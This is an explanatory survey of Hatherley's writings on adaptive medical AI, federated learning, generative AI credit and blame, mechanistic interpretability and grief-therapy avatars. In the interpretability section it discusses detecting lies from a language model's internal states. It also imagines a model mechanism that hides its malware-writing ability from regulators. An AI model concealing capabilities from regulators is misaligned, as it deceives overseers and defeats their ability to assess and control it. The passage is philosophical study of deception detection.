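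Change over time can be dangerous because an adaptive system may pick up a false association after approval, or suddenly lose what it had learned. It may also change faster than doctors can adjust to it. Differences between copies can be unfair, since one hospital's copy may stop improving while others get better. Yet if a manufacturer keeps all copies identical, the shared model may work well for the largest group of patients but badly for minorities. Hatherley and Sparrow think designers will have to choose between these harms case by case.

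Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, ask what this learning makes of the patient. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research aims at generalisable knowledge, while clinical practice aims at the good of the individual patient.
2. Training a medical ML system on patients' data in the first place is research.
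3. Learning after deployment is essentially the same process, and it mainly benefits future patients. The current patient would do just as well with a locked copy.
4. So using an adaptive system is research, and the patients whose data it learns from are research subjects.

They make an exception for a device that learns only about its wearer, such as an implant that gets better at predicting that person's seizures. They also point to a conflict of interest. Because the product improves with use, its manufacturer has a reason to encourage its use on patients who don't need it, particularly those with rare conditions.

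If they are right, ethics boards would have to review these systems, and patients would often have to consent. Shared learning would be especially hard to defend, since some patients would contribute to an update that makes care worse for people like themselves. The paper suggests letting a limited number of devices learn under research rules and then passing the results to the rest.

The argument relies heavily on the comparison with a locked copy, but the same reasoning would seem to call for ethics review of a surgeon's learning. She also learns from each operation, and later patients benefit, but nobody asks an ethics board to approve this. The authors could answer that she operates to help the patient in front of her, whereas a company designs continuous learning to improve its product. That difference is real, but it makes the argument depend on the company's purposes rather than on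 learning itself.

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several commentaries on the article. *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research* (2024) has the sceptical subtitle "Does the Cure Fit the Disease?" Other commentaries include *A Bioethics Assessment of Continuous Learning in Medicine and AI* by Rhodes, Darrow and colleagues (2024) and *The Fine Balance Between Complete Data Integrity in Medical Adaptive Machine Learning and the Protection of Research Participants* by Yamamoto, Ibuki and Nakazawa (2024). Balancing data integrity with the protection of participants is a practical problem, because every patient who refuses consent leaves a gap in the data, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

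Mitchell (2024), in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, reports that Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of a Boston hospital, proposed overseeing adaptive machine learning systems much as senior physicians supervise trainees. This fits the comparison with the surgeon, since trainees learn on real patients every day without turning them all into research subjects. But a supervisor can ask a trainee why she has changed her mind, which may not be possible with an opaque system.

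*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025) comes closer to Sparrow and Hatherley's position. It proposes putting systems that continue to learn into the treatment arm of a clinical trial, though it would also allow their use without a control group.

### When an update changes the answer

Even a locked system needs occasional updates, because its performance drops when it receives data unlike its training data. This can happen when a hospital replaces its record software, a neighbourhood gentrifies, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts thousands of worried people to get tested. Retraining can restore the system's performance, but Hatherley argues that it also creates a new kind of opacity.

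Hatherley starts from two kinds of opacity that Anders Søgaard had distinguished. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's internal numbers. Inference opacity means that they cannot say why the model gives a certain output for a certain input. Update opacity is a form of inference opacity in which experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

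Suppose a clinic offers a preventive drug to anyone whose ten-year risk of a heart attack is at least 10 per cent. In March its system estimates Maria's risk at 8.7 per cent, and her doctor advises against the drug. In June, after an update, the doctor enters the same values and gets 11.2 per cent. Perhaps the old version underestimated the risk for women like Maria and the new data corrected this. Or perhaps the laboratory changed its software, and the retrained system now misreads a cholesterol value. The doctor should offer the drug in the first case and report a fault in the second, but she can't tell which has happened, and even if the new version is better on average, it may be wrong about Maria.

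Doctors also learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people working with an AI could perform much worse after an update until they adjusted to the new version. Hatherley expects doctors to take longer to adjust if they can't see what changed.

He argues that ordinary post-hoc explanations don't help much because they describe only the current version. He wants researchers to develop "bi-factual" explanations, which compare two things that actually happened. Maria's doctor needs to know why the system's estimate rose from 8.7 per cent in March to 11.2 per cent in June. Explaining this may be easier than he suggests. If the clinic keeps the old version, it can run SHAP on both and compare the results, and might find that cholesterol accounts for 2 of the extra 2.5 points. The doctor would then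 know which factor to examine, but not whether its new weight is correct. Hatherley worries that such explanations would still be approximations and would give busy doctors more to read.

Developers could also issue an "update card" with each new version, listing changes in its accuracy, training data and known biases. Maria's doctor would learn about the system in general from the card, but probably not about Maria. Nobody could keep the cards current for a system that changes every other day.

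A different approach is to make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 past patients and the new one is right about 930, including 855 of those 900. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 93 per cent, and C is 855 ÷ 900, or 0.95. But the new version is wrong about 45 patients whom the old version got right, and doctors may have learned to trust it on cases like these. Developers can raise C, usually by giving up some of the improvement. To do so they also need to know the right answers, and Hatherley notes that doctors don't even agree on a definition of sepsis. Maria's case is harder, because whether or not she has a heart attack, nobody will learn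 whether her risk was 8.7 or 11.2 per cent.

Because of these difficulties, Hatherley returns to interpretable models. If Maria's score came from a simple points system, the doctor could see that high cholesterol now counted for three points instead of two. That would remove update opacity as he defines it. The doctor would still depend on the developers' evidence to judge whether they had a good reason for the extra point, as she depends on a medical society's evidence when it revises its guidelines.

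### Learning across hospitals

Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, describe how federated learning trains a shared model while each hospital keeps its own records. Their co-authors are Angela Ballantyne of the University of Otago and Ruben Pauwels, a dentistry researcher at Aarhus. In each round:

1. A central server chooses which hospitals will take part and sends them the current model.
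2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends back the changed internal numbers, but not the records.
3. The server combines the hospitals' numbers into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round.

The most common way to combine the locally trained models is a weighted average, in which hospitals with more data count for more. Suppose three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 patients, and after local training one of the model's numbers is 0.40 at the first, 0.60 at the second and 1.00 at the third. The new shared value is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.46. The smallest hospital's data have little effect on the result, even though its patients may really be different.

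In 2022 Hatherley and Sparrow discussed federated learning as one way to stop copies of an adaptive system from drifting apart, though they warned of its drawbacks for hospitals and some groups of patients. The later paper adds that nobody can examine all the training data in federated learning, whereas the developer of an ordinary black box can. It calls this problem "federation opacity". Combined with inference opacity, it creates what the paper calls a double black box, where people can see neither how the model reaches its outputs nor what data it learned from.

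Sabotage is harder to detect when developers cannot see hospitals' records. If one hospital sends back a strange update, the developer cannot check whether the hospital has unusual patients or an attacker has tampered with the data. Errors are hard to trace to the hospital that caused them, and a hospital can contribute carelessly prepared data and still benefit from the shared model. Developers also lose a useful kind of explanation, which traces an output to the training examples that most influenced it.

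Federation opacity adds little for a doctor or patient, since companies rarely show them the training data of ordinary systems either. It matters mainly to developers, regulators and the participating hospitals. The paper also exaggerates in saying that developers could not detect a skewed mix of patients. Hospitals can report how many patients they have of each age, sex and diagnosis without sharing individual records, though they would need to take care with very small groups.

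The published version of the paper, *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2026), puts more emphasis on fairness and accountability between institutions. In a commentary, *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) consider swarm learning, which replaces the central server with direct exchange between hospitals and a shared, tamper-resistant log. The log records who submitted each update, but not whether the underlying data were good. They argue that ensuring data quality requires hospitals to agree on standards and responsibilities before training starts. All but one of them work on a swarm learning project, which makes their caution about the technology more persuasive.

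Hatherley and his co-authors think supporters of federated learning overstate its main selling point, privacy. The records stay in the hospital, but a model can memorise details of them, and attackers can sometimes use it to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, a 2026 survey, also warns that updates and outputs can leak information. Defences need computing power that many hospitals lack, and some make the model less accurate or harder to explain.

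Patients may also object to how a hospital uses their data, even if none of it leaks. Hatherley and his colleagues imagine James, who has a history of body dysmorphia and learns that his records are helping to train a system that rates the attractiveness of people's faces before and after nose surgery. The hospital tells him that it didn't need his consent because it didn't share his data with anyone. Hatherley and his colleagues think consent may be necessary in such cases, but they don't insist on it in every case. Many patients will accept less control over their data once they understand the drawbacks of asking for consent, provided the research benefits the public, which the system in James's case probably would not.

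## Writings on generative AI and on interpretability research

Hatherley has also written about generative AI, which produces text, images or speech, with larger groups of co-authors. The four papers below have six to 14 authors each, so their claims are not his alone. He is first author only of the paper about avatars of the dead.

### Credit and blame

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that people who use a language model may deserve less credit for its good output without deserving less blame for its bad output. They start from ordinary ideas about responsibility. People earn credit for a good result through effort, talent or sacrifice. Blame requires less, because someone who carelessly causes harm deserves blame even if they meant well.

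A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT has shown little skill, so she deserves little credit however good the paper is. A pharmacist who has ChatGPT write a leaflet and prints it unread has made as little effort as the student. If a wrong dose in the leaflet makes a patient ill, his lack of effort doesn't excuse him, because it is what he did wrong.

Most cases fall between these. A writer who rewrites most of a model's draft earns some credit, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that credit depends on how much the person contributed. Blame varies too. A pharmacist who checked every dose against a reliable reference book was not careless if the book contained a misprint. The asymmetry predates AI, since it also applies to a student who copies from a friend, but AI may make it much more common. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn of "achievement gaps", where people supervise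 systems that produce good results for which no person can claim credit. A doctor who mostly approves a system's diagnoses, for example, would deserve blame for an error she carelessly let through, but little praise for the correct diagnoses.

In a co-authored paper, Hatherley argues that journals should require writers to state whether, how and why they used a language model, and to attach the prompts and the resulting text. The paper follows this rule, disclosing that ChatGPT was used to brainstorm. A year later, Hatherley denied that doctors must tell patients when they use machine learning systems. The two positions are compatible, because readers who know that a model wrote a text can check it more carefully, while patients can rarely check a diagnosis, although a patient who knew could ask for a second opinion.

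### Whether a model can be an artist

If the person who typed the prompt deserves little credit for a picture, perhaps the model deserves some. Williams, Hatherley and four colleagues discuss whether AI models can be artists in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* lists with its abstract. Many philosophers accept that human artists can make art with generative AI, but almost all deny that current models can be the authors of art. A central argument for this runs:

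1. Authoring a work of art is essentially an intentional process.
2. Current AI models have no intentions.
3. So current AI models do not author works of art.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for authorship, and cites empirical evidence that all three may arise in at least some generative models. It concludes that if these models are not artists, a lack of intentions is unlikely to be the reason, but it does not conclude that any model is an artist. A critic could still hold that artists need feelings or a life to draw on.

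Williams reaches a more mixed conclusion in his own paper, *Intention-like representations in language models?* He checks two kinds of internal representation against five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, and finds many similarities but also important differences.

The joint paper raises a problem for Hatherley's 2020 argument that patients cannot trust AI systems, partly because such systems have no motives. If some models may have intentions, he can no longer assume that AI systems in general lack motives. But his argument could still be sound, because a model that intends to finish a poem may still have no goodwill towards anyone, and nobody can hold it to account.

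### Looking for mechanisms inside neural networks

One way to test claims about a model's intentions is to look inside it. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find the parts of a neural network that produce its behaviour and work out how they interact. This work is meant for researchers, while post-hoc explanations are often meant for users such as doctors. Researchers form a hypothesis about what a part does, switch it off or strengthen it, and see how the output changes. Single neurons often don't have one clear function, so researchers look for "features", many of which seem to be patterns spread over many neurons. A feature might correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to a positive tone in a text.

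*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025), which Hatherley wrote with eight co-authors, argues that philosophers can help with some of the field's open problems. A revised version lists him at Macquarie University's Department of Philosophy and notes that he did the work at CPAI, which suggests that he has since moved.

One of these problems is how to divide a network into parts. A method may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on its settings. Many researchers take this as a sign that they have yet to find the true division, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, choosing the level that suits their question without asking which is the real one. Another problem is that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the thing it represents,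 which makes it easy to confuse what a model represents with how it does so.

The paper's best example concerns lie detection. Lying is usually defined as asserting something one does not believe, so a lie detector for AI would have to identify what a model believes. In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Azaria and Mitchell presented evidence that a classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that such classifiers generalised poorly, and that information inside a system counts as a belief only if the system uses it. A library, for example, contains information about chemistry but has no beliefs about it. Other researchers then built better test data and altered the internal patterns to check that the model's answers changed as expected.

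Developers with a reliable detector would still have to decide which kinds of concealment to remove. The authors imagine three mechanisms that researchers might find in a model. One hides the model's ability to write malware from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third directs a user who asks about chest pain to emergency care without offering a diagnosis. They would remove the first and keep the other two. The usual definition of deception, which they also discuss, already separates some of these cases. It requires someone to cause a false belief intentionally, so a model that openly refuses to give an address does not deceive. Ethics has more to contribute in the chest pain case, where the user may have a right to know the model's tentative diagnosis.

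All six people who wrote the paper on art also co-wrote this one, which calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions. They anticipate the objection that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves, and reply that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature. The exchange about beliefs partly supports this reply, because it shows that philosophers have improved the field's experiments, but it does not show that researchers would have missed the problem without their help.

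### Avatars of the dead in grief therapy

A postmortem avatar is an AI system tuned on a dead person's messages, emails or recordings so that it responds as that person might have. Joshua Barbeau, for example, used a service called Project December to make a chatbot of his late fiancée, Jessica. Much of the ethical debate is about people like Barbeau, who use avatars on their own. In *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (2026), Hatherley, Schiller and four other colleagues from CPAI think that therapists could, in principle, use avatars to treat grieving patients. This is a more hopeful view of AI and care than Hatherley has usually taken.

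They illustrate what they mean by therapeutic use with the example of Eric, a man in his twenties whose mother has died of cancer. The use is therapeutic if a therapist suggests that Eric make an avatar of her, talk to it over the coming week and keep a journal to discuss at their next session. It is not therapeutic if Eric makes the avatar on his own initiative, however much it comforts him, or if he becomes dependent on it and a therapist helps him give it up. The authors rely heavily on the therapist's supervision to reduce the risks, yet in their example Eric talks to the avatar alone, and the therapist may hear about it only days later.

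The authors draw on the dual-process model of grief, which divides grieving into two kinds of activity. Loss-oriented activities, such as yearning for the dead person or going over memories, deal with the loss itself. Restoration-oriented activities deal with life afterwards, for instance when a widower learns to cook or makes new friends. In healthy grieving, people move back and forth between the two. Those who get stuck in one are at greater risk of prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis for severe grief that lasts at least six or twelve months, depending on the diagnostic manual.

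The paper also relies on the idea of continuing bonds, meaning an ongoing inner relationship with the dead person. A widow may keep her husband's coat or tell him about her day. Such bonds can help people say goodbye or settle an old quarrel, but many hide them for fear of seeming unwell. The paper classes keeping up these bonds as a loss-oriented activity. An avatar would therefore mainly help with one side of grieving, and Eric's therapist would have to make sure that he also saw his friends.

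Hatherley and colleagues use fictionalism, the view that some ways of talking are useful make-believe and not literal claims, to explain how people can talk to an avatar without being deluded. Descriptive fictionalism about avatars holds that users treat the conversation as make-believe, much like theatregoers who join in a play. Prescriptive fictionalism holds that they ought to. Barbeau fits the descriptive version fairly well. "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica," he said, though his emotions did not follow. Rebecca Nolan's case is less clear. She learned that her mother was dying while she was building an avatar of her dead father, and part of her hoped that if the avatar worked she would not have to lose her mother too. Enough cases like hers would count against descriptive fictionalism but strengthen the case for the prescriptive version, because people who slip out of make-believe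 need help to stay in it. Hatherley and colleagues think a therapist is well placed to provide that help.

Their first proposal builds on the empty chair exercise, an established technique in which the patient speaks to the dead person as if they were in the room, then switches places and answers for them. The psychologist Robert Neimeyer used it with Maria, a 45-year-old woman grieving a terminated pregnancy, who told her daughter that she had been afraid of not being what her daughter needed. In the new version, an avatar would give the answers, which might make the dead person feel more present. A therapist could start with a letter to the dead person, move on to the ordinary exercise, and then introduce the avatar, later phasing it out as a slow goodbye. Therapists already avoid such exercises with some patients, including those with delusions or severe traumatic stress, and the proposal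 would exclude the same patients from using avatars.

Studies have found that the ordinary exercise relieves symptoms of complicated grief, but they don't show that the avatar version would. When Eric answers for his mother, he has to imagine the loss from her point of view. An avatar would answer in his place, and might say something that no therapist would risk. Christi Angel, a practising Christian, was deeply distressed when an avatar of her dead partner told her that he was "in hell". The authors acknowledge the difference and think only research can show whether it helps or harms.

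They also propose having patients make the avatar as a form of art therapy. Therapists already ask grieving patients to draw the dead person or make a memory box, partly because doing so requires them to decide how they want to remember the person. Eric would have to think about how his mother joked and which of her contradictions to keep. Current services leave little room for this, since they typically offer a menu of preset traits. This proposal looks safer than the empty chair one, because Eric might benefit from these decisions even if he hardly spoke to the finished avatar.

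### Objections and regulation

Critics of avatars worry that people who rely on them too much will avoid their grief instead of working through it. Hatherley and his co-authors reply that there is no clear line between natural and unnatural grieving, since doctors already prescribe antidepressants to grieving patients, and that what matters is whether the therapy works. This reply does not address avoidance, which is harmful on the dual-process model too.

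Avatars might also deceive patients into believing that the dead person is still there or returns their feelings. The authors answer that imaginary conversations help partly because they feel real, and they compare this with the placebo effect. They also find it condescending to assume that grieving people cannot tell fiction from reality, and expect therapists to screen out patients at particular risk. The placebo comparison does not help them much, because a patient who takes a placebo usually has a false belief about it, whereas on prescriptive fictionalism Eric should know exactly what he is talking to.

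Companies earn more when people use their avatars more, so they have a reason to encourage addiction. According to the authors, drug companies have similar incentives, and the response in medicine is to regulate drugs instead of giving them up. That is a fair reply to anyone who would ban avatars outright. But the comparison is not very reassuring, because the American opioid epidemic began with drugs that regulators had approved and doctors prescribed.

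The dead may have rights as well. Eric's mother may never have agreed to a simulation, and it may misrepresent her. A therapist might even want an inaccurate simulation, for example one that leaves out an abusive parent's hostile language so that the patient can work towards forgiveness. The authors compare the avatar to an actor, who may take liberties with a historical figure, and note that therapy is private. This is a good answer to the concern about accuracy, but it does not settle whether a company may process a dead woman's private messages. Hatherley and other colleagues raised a similar question about James, whose hospital, without asking him, used his records to train a system for nose surgery.

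The last objection is that therapists may not need avatars, because they can use a deepfake to look like the dead person while still controlling what is said. The authors reply that patients have no part in making a deepfake, and that an avatar can reproduce the dead person's way of writing and recall details of their life better than a therapist can. These two advantages conflict, because Eric has less to decide when the software copies more from his mother's messages.

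Regulation would be difficult too. The bioethicist Craig Klugman has suggested that the US Food and Drug Administration might approve avatars as treatments for mental health professionals to prescribe. That is conceivable for services such as Project December, which openly offer simulations of the dead. But many people make avatars with Replika, which is marketed as a companion app, and it would be odd to regulate all of Replika as a medical device because some of its users are grieving. Privacy law would also be hard to apply, because what Eric tells the avatar in a therapy session might count as medical data, while the same words typed into a consumer app at home ordinarily would not. The authors also warn that where separate bodies regulate AI and medical devices, developers could exploit disputes over which rules apply.

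Hatherley and his co-authors call current avatar systems "neither medically advisable nor ethically ready for clinical deployment", and say there is too little evidence to tell whether avatars help bereaved patients, harm them or make no difference. Even if later evidence is favourable, they expect avatars to suit only some patients. They want grief therapists, psychologists, bioethicists and developers to study the question together, because bereaved people are already using avatars, with or without a therapist.
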